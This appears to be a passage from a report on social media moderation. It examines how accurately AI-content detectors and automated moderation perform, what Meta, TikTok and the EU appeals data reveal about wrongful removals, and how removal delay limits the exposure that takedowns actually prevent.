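A detector that examines the content itself can work without marks. The most detailed account of one inside a large platform comes from Meta. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that uses a post's text and its image, or a frame of its video, to classify whether AI made the content. The team keeps collecting new posts and retraining the model as new generators appear.

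| Posts from | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Threads | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| Instagram | 83.5% | 88.3% |
| Facebook | 81.8% | 88.8% |
| All three | 85.3% | 88.6% |

Taken at face value, the model catches about 85 of every 100 AI-made posts, and about 89 of every 100 posts it flags are AI-made. But these numbers depend on Meta's labels for the test posts, which it assigned by a rule because it had no independent record of the posts' origin. Meta labelled a post AI-made if its text or comments contained terms such as "ai-generated" or "Midjourney", or if an earlier version of the model predicted an AI-related keyword or hashtag for it. It labelled all other posts not AI-made. The team then grouped similar posts and kept the largest groups, with some human confirmation.

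This procedure leaves out many of the posts that matter most, because people who pass off AI images as photographs don't write "Midjourney" under them. Suppose a platform carries 1,000 AI-made posts, of which 400 mention AI and 600 do not. If the detector catches 85% of the first group and 50% of the second, it finds 640 posts (340 plus 300), so its true recall is 64%. Measured on the first group alone, its recall would be 85%. The 50% is invented, and Meta's results don't show the real figure. Using an earlier model's predictions as labels may also overstate the detector's performance, since the two models share training and could easily miss the same posts.

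The same problem affects precision in the opposite direction. If the detector correctly flags an AI image but nobody has said the image is AI-made, the test counts the flag as a mistake. Meta's true precision could therefore be higher than 88.6%.

The detector does more than look for the word "AI", though. During training, the team hid 90% of the text so that the model would have to learn from the images. When they left all the text in, recall fell to 50% because the model relied too heavily on verbal clues. That suggests many of the AI-made test posts could not be identified from the text the model received, perhaps because the word "AI" was in the comments instead.

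Public test sets, where someone other than Meta decided the answers, allow a partial check. The team took a version of the model from before its final training and trained it on FakeClue, a public collection of real and fake images. It was 98.6% accurate on FakeClue's test images but only 83.9% accurate on LOKI, a separate collection with different material. Even a good detector therefore loses accuracy when its test material differs from its training material. On Chameleon, a set of highly realistic AI images, the version trained on social media posts reached 86.0% without further adjustment, while the best of ten older detectors reached 62.6%.

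The detector tended to miss material unlike ordinary social media pictures, such as screenshots of documents, and large real images with a small AI-made region. Meta runs it only on posts with more than 500 views. In a trial, Meta used the results to show some users fewer posts from creators who relied heavily on AI, but exempted creators with high engagement. The published numbers measure how well the model recognises AI content, but do not show how many scams or abusive images Meta stopped with it.

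### Image, video and audio detectors

Gatekeepers without Meta's resources can buy a detector. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial services on the same 100 images, 79 fake and 21 real, chosen to be difficult. The images included face swaps, stills from AI videos and real photographs with small AI edits, and most were small and heavily compressed.

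The last column of the table gives each service's AUC, which is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

| Service | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 of 21 | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 of 21 | 0.89 |
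| TruthScan | 35% | 0 of 21 | 0.92 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 of 21 | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 of 21 | 0.70 |

TruthScan separated fake images from real ones slightly better than Reality Defender, but caught fewer than half as many fakes because of where the threshold was set. TruthScan gave most fakes higher scores than most real images, but many of those scores were below the 50% at which the researchers counted an image as fake. An operator could catch more fakes by lowering the threshold, but would also label more real images as fake. Recall, the share of fakes a detector catches, can therefore depend as much on the threshold as on the detector's ability.

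The test is too small to show which service is best. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each detector once, and with only 21 real images, the difference between three mistakes and none could be due to chance. But the results do show that using a commercial detector can mean anything from catching nearly all difficult fakes to missing three-quarters of them. General-purpose AI models were not a good substitute. Gemini caught 52% of the fakes and Claude Opus 4.8 caught 35%.

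Video results are worse, at least for the detectors that academics publish. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make 2,420 five-second clips of a single person speaking, and mixed them with 271 real clips. They removed the sound and excluded clips with captions or several people, so detectors had to rely on the picture. Nine recent detectors had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.94 on an earlier collection of face swaps and talking faces, but between 0.44 and 0.70 on the new clips. The researchers also compared types of generator for the two detectors that analyse movement over time. Both did worse on clips from closed commercial systems than on clips from open-source ones. One had an AUC of 0.35 on the commercial clips, which means it usually rated the real video as more suspicious than the fake.

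All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of real videos with altered faces. The new clips are entirely synthetic and may not contain the traces those detectors learned to find. The test is good evidence against buying a detector and never updating it, but weaker evidence about companies that keep retraining on recent material, as Meta does.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested detectors on fake footage of the kind that spreads during a war or disaster. They used nine video generators to make 16,056 fakes from the first frames of 1,830 real clips. Seven conventional detectors averaged AUCs between 0.44 and 0.57, compared with 0.68 to 0.99 on older public tests. The researchers also put some of the videos through a simulation of being shared on social media. AI models specially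 trained to detect generated video caught an average of 46.0% of the fakes before the simulation and 1.4% after it. Platforms often receive a video after people have already shared it elsewhere, so a detector's performance on original files may be a poor guide to its performance on the copies that reach users, even if nobody has deliberately tried to evade detection.

Human reviewers do not reliably catch what the filters miss. In Shykula and colleagues' study, people correctly identified 52.6% of the fake clips and 76.0% of the real ones. In Liang and colleagues' study, reviewers identified 68.6% of the videos from open-source generators but only 52.9% of those from closed ones. Sending a doubtful clip to a person therefore helps mainly when that person can check facts outside the clip, such as whether Fogle agreed to the endorsement.

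The evidence for audio is more encouraging but much thinner. Early in 2026 the New York Times ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. Thompson, in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, reports that seven of them could check audio. The two best, Sensity and Resemble.ai, recognised AI-made voices and music even after heavy alteration, and also identified the real voices as real. The article does not give each tool's catch rate. A voice detector could be useful to a phone company or a bank only if it also works on short, noisy calls, which the article does not cover.

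Detectors in the same test were more accurate on simple AI images than on complicated ones, and on real images than on fakes. Most missed real photographs partly altered with AI. For example, they labeled an altered picture of an arrested woman, posted by the White House, as real. Deshmukh and colleagues also considered small AI edits to real photographs the hardest type of image in their test, and Meta's team reported the same weakness. Such edits are an easy way to deceive people, since most of the picture is genuine.

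### AI-written text

A June 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI suggests that software can now recognise some kinds of AI-written text more reliably than many people believe. Mike Perkins of British University Vietnam, whom Thompson interviewed, had found text detectors unreliable in earlier research.

Epoch AI collected 495 passages by 99 established writers of blogs, fiction and scientific papers, all published before 2022 and so almost certainly free of AI text. For each writer, it showed an AI model five passages and asked for a new piece in the same style. It then gave the model only a short, plain request for another piece on the same topic. It did this with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced 297 passages of each type. Every passage was about 500 words long.

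| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plainly prompted AI passages missed | Imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 32 of 297 (11%) |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |

When AI text was produced by a plain request, the three detectors caught almost all of it, and two of them flagged none of the 495 human passages. Their true error rate on human writing could still be as high as about 0.6%, and it may be higher because several passages came from each writer. Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 mistakes were in fiction, where it flagged 10% of the human passages.

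Asking the model to imitate a writer was enough to get 10% to 18% of passages past the detectors. That share varied a lot by genre. Pangram missed one of 99 fiction imitations but 25 of 99 scientific ones, including 16 of the 33 by Gemini. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI, as a miss. If a gatekeeper treated "Mixed" as a warning instead, Pangram's miss rate would fall from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%.

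AI text can therefore be detected in passages of this length that come straight from a current model. It may still be impossible to detect in the messages that an email provider or a social platform has to screen. A phishing email or a comment is often much shorter than 500 words, and Epoch AI did not test text altered by paraphrasing tools or human editing. A fake news article promoting an investment scheme is long enough, but its author has a reason to ask the model to imitate a newspaper's style, and that kind of request made detection harder.

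Text detectors may be more useful on large batches, for example to reveal that hundreds of accounts posing as unconnected people are posting unedited AI text.

### Languages other than English

These results may not carry over to other languages. Epoch AI does not report its results by language, so its low error rates don't show how well screening would work on posts in Hindi or Swahili. The video tests don't measure differences between languages either. Shykula and colleagues removed the sound, and Rijsbosch and colleagues judged posts mainly by their pictures because they could not assess audio consistently across languages.

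Rijsbosch and colleagues report that the research group AI Forensics audited AI-made content around elections, including those in Poland and France, and found most of the posts unlabelled. These were small studies without a matching English sample, so they cannot show whether the platforms did worse in Polish or French than in English. A metadata reader should work equally well whatever language is spoken in a video. Text detectors and classifiers that rely on captions have to learn each language from examples, and could be much weaker in languages where they have had few examples.

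## How much acceptable material is removed by mistake?

Most posts break no rules, so even a filter that rarely flags acceptable posts can be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules. A filter with 90% recall catches 900 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable posts. Of the 10,890 posts it flags, 900 break the rules, so its precision is about 8%. The filter at the invented advertising network had the same false positive rate and lower recall, but its precision was 45% because scams made up 1% of the adverts rather than 0.1%.

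If *v* is the share of posts that violate the rules, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then:

precision = *vr* / (*vr* + (1 − *v*)*f*)

When violations are rare, precision depends mainly on how small *f* is compared with *v*. To reach 91% precision at the same recall, the filter could wrongly flag at most 89 of the 999,000 acceptable posts, or about 1 in 11,000.

A company can improve precision without such an exact filter by first narrowing the set of posts it screens. Suppose users report 20,000 of the million posts, including 800 of the violating ones. The original filter, applied only to the reported posts, catches 720 violations and wrongly flags 192 acceptable posts, so its precision is 79%. However, it never examines the 200 violating posts that nobody reported. Having people check each flag also improves precision, but it costs money and takes time.

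### Two ways to count Meta's mistakes

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake. Meta first published such figures in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), where it also said it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced. That figure is much lower because it is a share of all content, not of removals.

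Both can be true because they divide the same mistakes by different totals. If Meta removes 5,000 of a million posts and 450 of those removals are wrong, the mistakes are 9% of removals but 0.045% of posts. The second percentage is small mainly because Meta removes so few posts. Even if all 5,000 removals were wrong, the mistakes would be only 0.5% of posts.

Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day across both platforms. These counts fit Meta's percentages, since people produced hundreds of billions of posts and comments in those three months.

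Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates precision by having reviewers re-examine a sample of the content it has removed. Two people may check the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. The estimate covers most but not all of Meta's enforcement actions, and it combines mistakes made by software with those made by human reviewers. The reviewers apply Meta's own rules, so removing a post that broke a bad rule counts as correct.

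An average can hide large differences between types of content. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose Facebook removed 300 million pieces of spam and was right 92% of the time, and removed 8 million posts for violence and was right 60% of the time. Overall precision would still be 91%, although two in five removals for violence were wrong. Meta estimates precision separately for each type of harm when it calculates the number of mistakes, but its headline figures are averages for a whole platform.

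Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" at the end of 2025.

### What other platforms report

The EU now requires large platforms to publish accuracy figures for their automated moderation in a standard format. Accuracy here means the share of all decisions to flag a post or let it through that were right. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the first set of figures, for the second half of 2025. Five of the entries show how hard the figures are to use.

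| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| YouTube, users' posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's filter apparently missed 99.85% of violations but still classified 98.9% of posts correctly. Because nearly all posts are acceptable, a filter that flagged nothing would be right about nearly all of them. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless for measuring either missed harm or mistaken removals.

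The platforms also seem to have tested their systems on very different material. If each platform's three numbers describe one set of posts, about 1% of YouTube's set broke the rules, compared with about 96% of TikTok's. Snapchat's numbers cannot describe one set, because precision of 94% and recall of 95% would make accuracy at least 89%. Snapchat may have combined results from different countries or systems. The table therefore cannot be used to rank the platforms.

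TikTok said that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today (2026). TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in those six months, 93.8% of them automatically, so a 2.4% error rate among the automated removals would mean roughly 2.5 million were wrongful. TikTok's earlier release, *Digital Services Act* (2025), claimed 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, but that is a different measure, so the drop to 97.6% does not show that the system got worse.

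TikTok's 97.6% figure for the EU depends on what it means by "confirmed". In an earlier report, TikTok (2023) judged its automated systems by the outcomes of user appeals. That method can count a wrongful removal as correct if the user does not appeal. If TikTok still uses it, 97.6% is too high. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* reports that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, which is twice the error rate it claims in the EU. This gives some reason to doubt the EU figure, but the worldwide total includes decisions by human moderators, so the two are not directly comparable.

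### What appeals can and cannot show

Appeals provide evidence that does not depend on a company's own sampling. In two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that EU users had appealed internally, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Those almost 50 million reversals include decisions about accounts and about posts that platforms had hidden or restricted but not removed.

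People who have done nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal, so a 30% success rate among appeals does not mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 50,000 of the removals (5%) are mistakes. If 20% of the wrongly treated users appeal and 2% of the others do, the platform receives 10,000 justified appeals and 19,000 unjustified ones. A perfect review would reverse 34% of the appealed decisions. The other 40,000 mistakes would remain because those users never appealed.

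Appeals can still give some evidence of wrongful removals. *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, by Davy, a former data scientist on a content-safety team, reports that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled within a quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number that succeeded more than doubled. Davy infers that wrongful removals rose at least somewhat, but does not use the appeals to calculate what share of the actions were correct, because some groups of people appeal much more readily than others.

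Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. The largest collection of results comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre reviews each post against the platform's own rules, and its decisions are not binding.

| What the user challenged | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform's decision overturned |
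|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove a post | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Refusal to remove a post reported as hate speech | More than 1,400 | 70% |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The hate speech cases are also counted in the row above them. The table leaves out more than 7,000 cases that the Centre decided in the user's favour only because the platform had not supplied the content. Counting these as mistakes would raise the overall rate from 59% to 88%, but they show only that the platforms failed to cooperate.

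Like internal appeals, these cases are not a random sample. Campaign groups submitted many of the hate speech disputes, and they had an incentive to choose posts that clearly broke the rules. One of them, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases. Most of its disputes concerned posts in Slovak that the platforms' automatic filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. This is consistent with the concern that filters are weaker in smaller languages, but it doesn't show how much weaker.

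The disputes show that, under the same rules, platforms both remove acceptable material and leave up material they should remove. In fraud cases, the Centre overturned 19 of 33 removals and 36 of 45 refusals to remove. A stricter fraud filter would probably miss less fraud but remove more acceptable material.

### Do fewer mistakes mean more harm?

Raising a given filter's threshold for removal means that it removes less acceptable material by mistake but misses more harmful material. A better filter can reduce both kinds of mistake. Meta's recent history is an imperfect test of whether the filter has improved or only the threshold has moved.

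In January 2025 Meta limited its proactive searches to the most serious violations and loosened its rules on hate speech. It then reported about 50% fewer enforcement mistakes in the United States, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75% by the next quarter.

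Those reductions do not show that Meta's decisions became more accurate, because Facebook's spam removals also fell by half worldwide, from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. If the same share of removals is mistaken, removing half as much halves the number of mistakes. Social Media Today objects that less enforcement means fewer errors but also lets more harmful content through.

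Harm rose somewhat by Meta's own measure, prevalence, which counts views. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, or about one extra view in every 10,000. Meta blamed a spike in March. Violent and graphic content rose more and has stayed higher since.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content on Facebook, share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
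|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | More people sharing it, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely a change in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta attributes only the first of these increases, and only in part, to looser enforcement. That increase amounts to two or three extra views in every 10,000. The level roughly tripled over the whole period, but the change in labelling makes it impossible to tell how much of that rise was real. The fall at the end of 2025 suggests that detection settings affect how much violent content people see.

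Prevalence also leaves out posts that a platform used to prohibit but now allows, whatever effect they have on the people they target. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest number since 2018. Meta had just decided to allow some posts attacking immigrants and LGBTQ people, so those posts no longer count as violations.

Nudity on Facebook provides the best evidence that a platform can reduce the prevalence of prohibited content without making its removals less precise. The prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits large language models with closing gaps in enforcement. Average precision on Facebook did not fall compared with the "more than 90%" of the previous year. But that average covers every kind of removal, so precision for nudity could still have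 fallen. Meta also said in March that its next reports would use AI tools to measure prevalence, so part of the drop may come from the change in measurement.

Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, also reports Meta's claim that its language models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. By June 2026 the models had taken over about half of review requests. If the comparison is right, replacing people with models reduces errors while catching more violations, but the improvement is modest. If reviewers were wrong in 10% of cases, the models would be wrong in 8.7%, and Meta would still make more mistakes in total if it reviewed over 15% more material.

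### When the mistake costs someone an account

Meta's precision figures cover pieces of content, not account bans. Someone whose account is wrongly banned can lose years of photographs, a business or contact with other people, and nobody outside Meta knows how often these bans happen.

More than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about losing access to their accounts. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* draws on interviews with users whom Meta had wrongly accused of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. A 21-year-old in Texas wondered whether software had mistaken her and a friend in bikini tops for children. A man with advanced lung cancer, who was accused of breaking cybersecurity rules instead, lost access for 12 days to the support groups he called his lifeline.

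Human review did not always correct mistaken bans. The BBC understands that a moderator checked the case of a former teacher in London and upheld his ban. Instagram later apologised and restored his account, then banned him again within hours of the BBC asking about it.

Child exploitation is serious enough to justify a low threshold for action, but a low threshold makes false accusations more likely, and they are unusually damaging. In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery relating to children. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, 6,350 people would have been falsely accused.

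More recent complaints concern appeals as much as bans. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), Camille Hanson describes losing an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal after a week and told her she could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking the company to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. Meta said that its older tools, not its newer AI, had banned the five accounts the New York Times asked about.

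Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, has "due process concerns" about account bans (Bell, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, 2026). The European Commission also found, in a preliminary decision, that Facebook and Instagram do not let users challenge moderation effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). There has been little independent review so far. Appeals Centre Europe accepted more than 4,600 disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta provided the relevant content in fewer than 100 of them.

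Wrongly removing an account can do damage quickly. On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of activity. The next day it said its security software had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken the account down. Real protests also produce the bursts of activity that can be a sign of a fake campaign.

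In Brazil that month, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting the campaign's reach. Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring either candidate, but prosecutors argued that the errors had not affected the two sides equally. Wallace reports that Meta's measures for the rest of the race included having a person review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Most users have no such guarantee, and Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average to reach a decision.

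### Removing speech or labelling it

Civil-liberties objections to automatic removal concern who makes the rules as well as how often the software errs. In the first half of 2025, platforms in the EU made 99% of their moderation decisions under their own terms, not in response to reports of illegal content. A private company therefore decides what millions of people may publish. It often doesn't tell users which post it acted against, and those it wrongs must prove their case to the same company. Scanning private messages also raises privacy objections.

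The 99% includes illegal material. Trujillo and colleagues found that several platforms file illegal content under their own terms, and Snapchat marked 28.9% of its removals under those terms as illegal too. Fraud, for example, is a crime even when a platform removes it under its own terms. The objection is much stronger for nudity or political speech. In one of Appeals Centre Europe's cases, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the image complied with Meta's requirement to blur the nipples. The photographer complained in December 2025, and Meta restored the picture in March.

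A common reply is that a company can label doubtful material instead of removing it. The post stays online, the audience can judge it, and a mistake is easier to correct. This is often a sensible compromise when the material's only fault is that viewers may take it for real.

Labels can be wrong or misleading too. In 2024 photographers complained that Instagram was putting "Made with AI" on real photographs that they had only retouched with AI tools. The software had correctly found a mark from an AI tool, but the label gave viewers the wrong idea of what the mark meant. Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Detectors that examine the content itself can also mistake human work for AI output, as some of the commercial image and text detectors did.

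AI-made images are more common than most violations, so at the same accuracy a smaller share of labels will be wrong, but many real photographs can still be mislabelled. Suppose 100,000 of a million images are AI-made, and a detector catches 85% of those while flagging 2% of the real photographs. The platform correctly labels 85,000 images and mislabels 18,000 photographs, so about 17% of its labels are wrong. A wrong label on a holiday picture may be a nuisance, but on a photograph of a war crime it could lead viewers to dismiss genuine evidence.

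Whether a platform should label more freely than it removes depends on how much harm labels prevent, as well as how much damage wrong labels do. In the earlier example, the network should block any advert with more than a 10% chance of being a scam. Suppose a wrong label does a tenth as much damage as a wrongful removal. If a correct label prevents a third of the harm, the threshold falls to about 3%, and the network should label much more than it removes. If the label prevents only a tenth of the harm, the threshold stays at 10%. Viewers who see an AI label on a fabricated picture of a flood learn what they need to know. The same label on a scam advert may achieve little, because an honest advertiser's AI-made picture can carry it too.

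## Does removal come early enough to reduce exposure and harm?

Removing a post does not protect people who have already seen it, so a platform can be right about every removal and still prevent little harm. Meta's regular reports give the number of removals, but not the share of each post's potential audience that saw it before it was removed. Researchers have had to estimate that share by tracking when public posts appear, how they gather likes and comments, and when they disappear.

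### How quickly a post reaches its audience

Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, used daily records of posts from 2,551 American news pages on Facebook around the January 2021 Capitol riot. For each post that disappeared, they used surviving posts from the same page to estimate how much more engagement (likes and other reactions, shares and comments) it would have received.

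In a normal three-week period before the riot, 3,843 of 1.35 million posts disappeared, after a median of 21 hours online. Across all posts, 90% of engagement came within 30 hours of posting. The removals prevented only 21% of the removed posts' predicted engagement.

A simple model gives almost the same result. If engagement decays exponentially and 90% of it comes in the first 30 hours, the remaining engagement falls by 90% every 30 hours. Removal after *t* hours then prevents a fraction 10^(−*t*/30) of total engagement.

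| Removed after | Share of engagement prevented |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% |
| 6 hours | 63% |
| 21 hours | 20% |
| 30 hours | 10% |
| 48 hours | 2.5% |

The close match at 21 hours is partly luck, because the posts were not all removed at the same age. If half had been removed after one hour and half after 41 hours, the average would still be 21 hours, but the removals would have prevented 48% of engagement. A platform's average delay is therefore a poor guide to how much exposure it prevents.

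Newer data suggest that engagement with real posts falls faster at first, and more slowly later, than the exponential model predicts. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, repeated the exercise on Facebook news posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and estimated that removals prevented 24–30% of predicted engagement. They checked 2.6 million posts every two to six hours in the summer of 2023, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025). The typical post received half its engagement within three hours, while the model predicts nine. After 48 hours, 16.5% of its engagement was still to come, compared with 2.5% in the model. Removal after three hours would therefore prevent only about half of a typical post's engagement, not the 79% that the model predicts,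 while removal after two days would prevent a little more than the model predicts.

Only 61 of the 3,843 posts in the first study had gone viral, but they accounted for 45% of the engagement with removed posts. They also stayed up slightly longer, for a median of 24 hours. In the hour before the typical removal time, a viral post gained about 1,600 engagements and an ordinary post fewer than eight. Facebook could have prevented far more exposure by dealing with those 61 posts first.

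Later removals prevented almost no engagement. From 12 January 2021, six days after the Capitol riot, Facebook began taking down older posts, apparently to apply new rules. The posts it removed more than 30 hours after publication had already received more than 99% of their predicted engagement.

The researchers could not see who had deleted a post. A charity for missing children, for example, told them it takes down its own appeals when a child is found. But its posts had usually been online for days, while most of the other deleted posts disappeared within 30 hours and came from many unrelated pages, which suggests that Facebook had removed them. In the newer study, most of the removed posts were some form of spam, so the results may not apply to threats or sexual images, which a platform might handle faster.

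A more important limitation for judging automatic filters is that both studies miss posts that Facebook blocked before publication. The 21% figure therefore measures only the effect of removing posts after publication. Suppose people try to upload 1,000 equally popular harmful posts. Software blocks 800 before publication, the platform removes another 100 after 21 hours, and 100 stay online. The late removals prevent only about a fifth of the engagement with the posts removed, but the platform still prevents 82% of total engagement. Removing those 100 posts after one hour would raise that to 89%.

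Views of paid adverts also build up differently over time, because the advertiser's budget determines when people see them. If a scam campaign spends its money evenly over ten days, stopping it after 21 hours prevents 91% of its views.

### Can removal after a day still work?

Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, are more optimistic about removal after 24 hours, even on Twitter, where posts fade quickly. They studied how tweets on two contentious topics led to further tweets, then calculated how many of these further tweets a platform would prevent by removing each harmful tweet a day after it appeared.

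Their model resembles the spread of a disease. Under the hashtag #climatescam, a typical tweet led directly to 0.75 others on average, and each of those led to 0.75 more. One tweet therefore produces four in total, counting itself:

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4

Half of the direct responses came within about seven and a half minutes, but in the fitted model about 14% of them were still to come after a day. Removing each harmful tweet after a day cuts its direct responses from an average of 0.75 to about 0.65, and the total from 4 to about 2.8, a 29% reduction. For tweets tagged #americafirst or #americansfirst, which typically set off shorter chains, the reduction was 13%.

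Late removal is more useful when chains are longer. If each tweet led directly to 0.9 others with the same timing, removal would cut the total by 55%, from ten tweets to about 4.5. For this reason, Schneider and Rizoiu advise concentrating on the most viral content.

Schneider and Rizoiu's estimates are closer to those of the Facebook studies than their conclusions are. Their 13% and 29% for typical tweets lie on either side of Goldstein and colleagues' 21%, but the estimates differ for viral posts. Goldstein and colleagues counted engagement with the removed post but not with later posts it inspired, so they may have underestimated the benefit of preventing those later posts. Schneider and Rizoiu, on the other hand, assume that the platform finds every harmful response and removes it after 24 hours too. No platform does this, and filters that miss a large share of new material would stop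 far fewer chains of responses.

The service matters as well. Schneider and Rizoiu quote estimates of how long a post takes to receive half its engagement:

| Platform | Time to half of engagement |
|---|---|
| Twitter | 24 minutes |
| Facebook | 105 minutes |
| Instagram | 20 hours |
| LinkedIn | 24 hours |
| YouTube | 8.8 days |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months |

Removing a YouTube video after a full day would still prevent about 92% of its engagement if engagement declined exponentially. People find videos and saved images through search for months, so a delay that makes removal nearly useless on Twitter may be acceptable for this content.

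### Long delays in the EU's records

The Facebook studies cover news pages, not illegal material in general. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines moderation decisions from 2024 in which five platforms classified the content as illegal. The decisions come from a public EU database that records when someone posted each item and when the platform acted. The study fitted a curve to these data to estimate the average delay between posting and action.

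| Platform | Decisions | Estimated average delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

These averages combine very different cases. Copyright claims accounted for 92% of YouTube's decisions and took 276 days on average, while hate speech took 12 days. Privacy violations on YouTube took 2,362 days, or about six and a half years, probably because people objected to old videos. On TikTok, the average was one day for material that endangered children, six days for non-consensual intimate imagery and 54 days for fraud.

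The audit relies on platforms' own records, which they supply inconsistently. It leaves out decisions made under platforms' own terms, which are nearly all of their decisions, so it covers only a small and possibly unusual part of their work. For example, it would not include a scam that software blocks within a minute under the platform's rules. The audit may therefore make moderation of harmful material look slower than it usually is. For the decisions it does cover, it probably understates delays, because the fitted curve gives too little weight to the longest ones.

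Truong and colleagues estimated how such delays affect exposure by simulating about 10,000 accounts that post, follow one another and reshare each other's posts. At each step, every illegal post has the same chance of removal, and a removed post vanishes from all feeds. The researchers compared runs with different average removal delays to runs without removal.

Removal eliminated 95–100% of the illegal content in circulation and of its views when the average delay was below nine hours. It reduced views by only about 60% when the delay averaged one day, and it made almost no difference to how much illegal content was in people's feeds when the average exceeded 46 days. By this estimate, TikTok's removals did some good in 2024, while those of Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube did almost none.

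The 60% looks high compared with the roughly 20% that Facebook achieved after about a day. One reason is that the simulated delays vary widely. When the average is 24 hours, half the posts are removed within 17 hours and about a fifth within six, and those early removals prevent most of the exposure. Deleting a post from every feed also stops anyone from resharing it.

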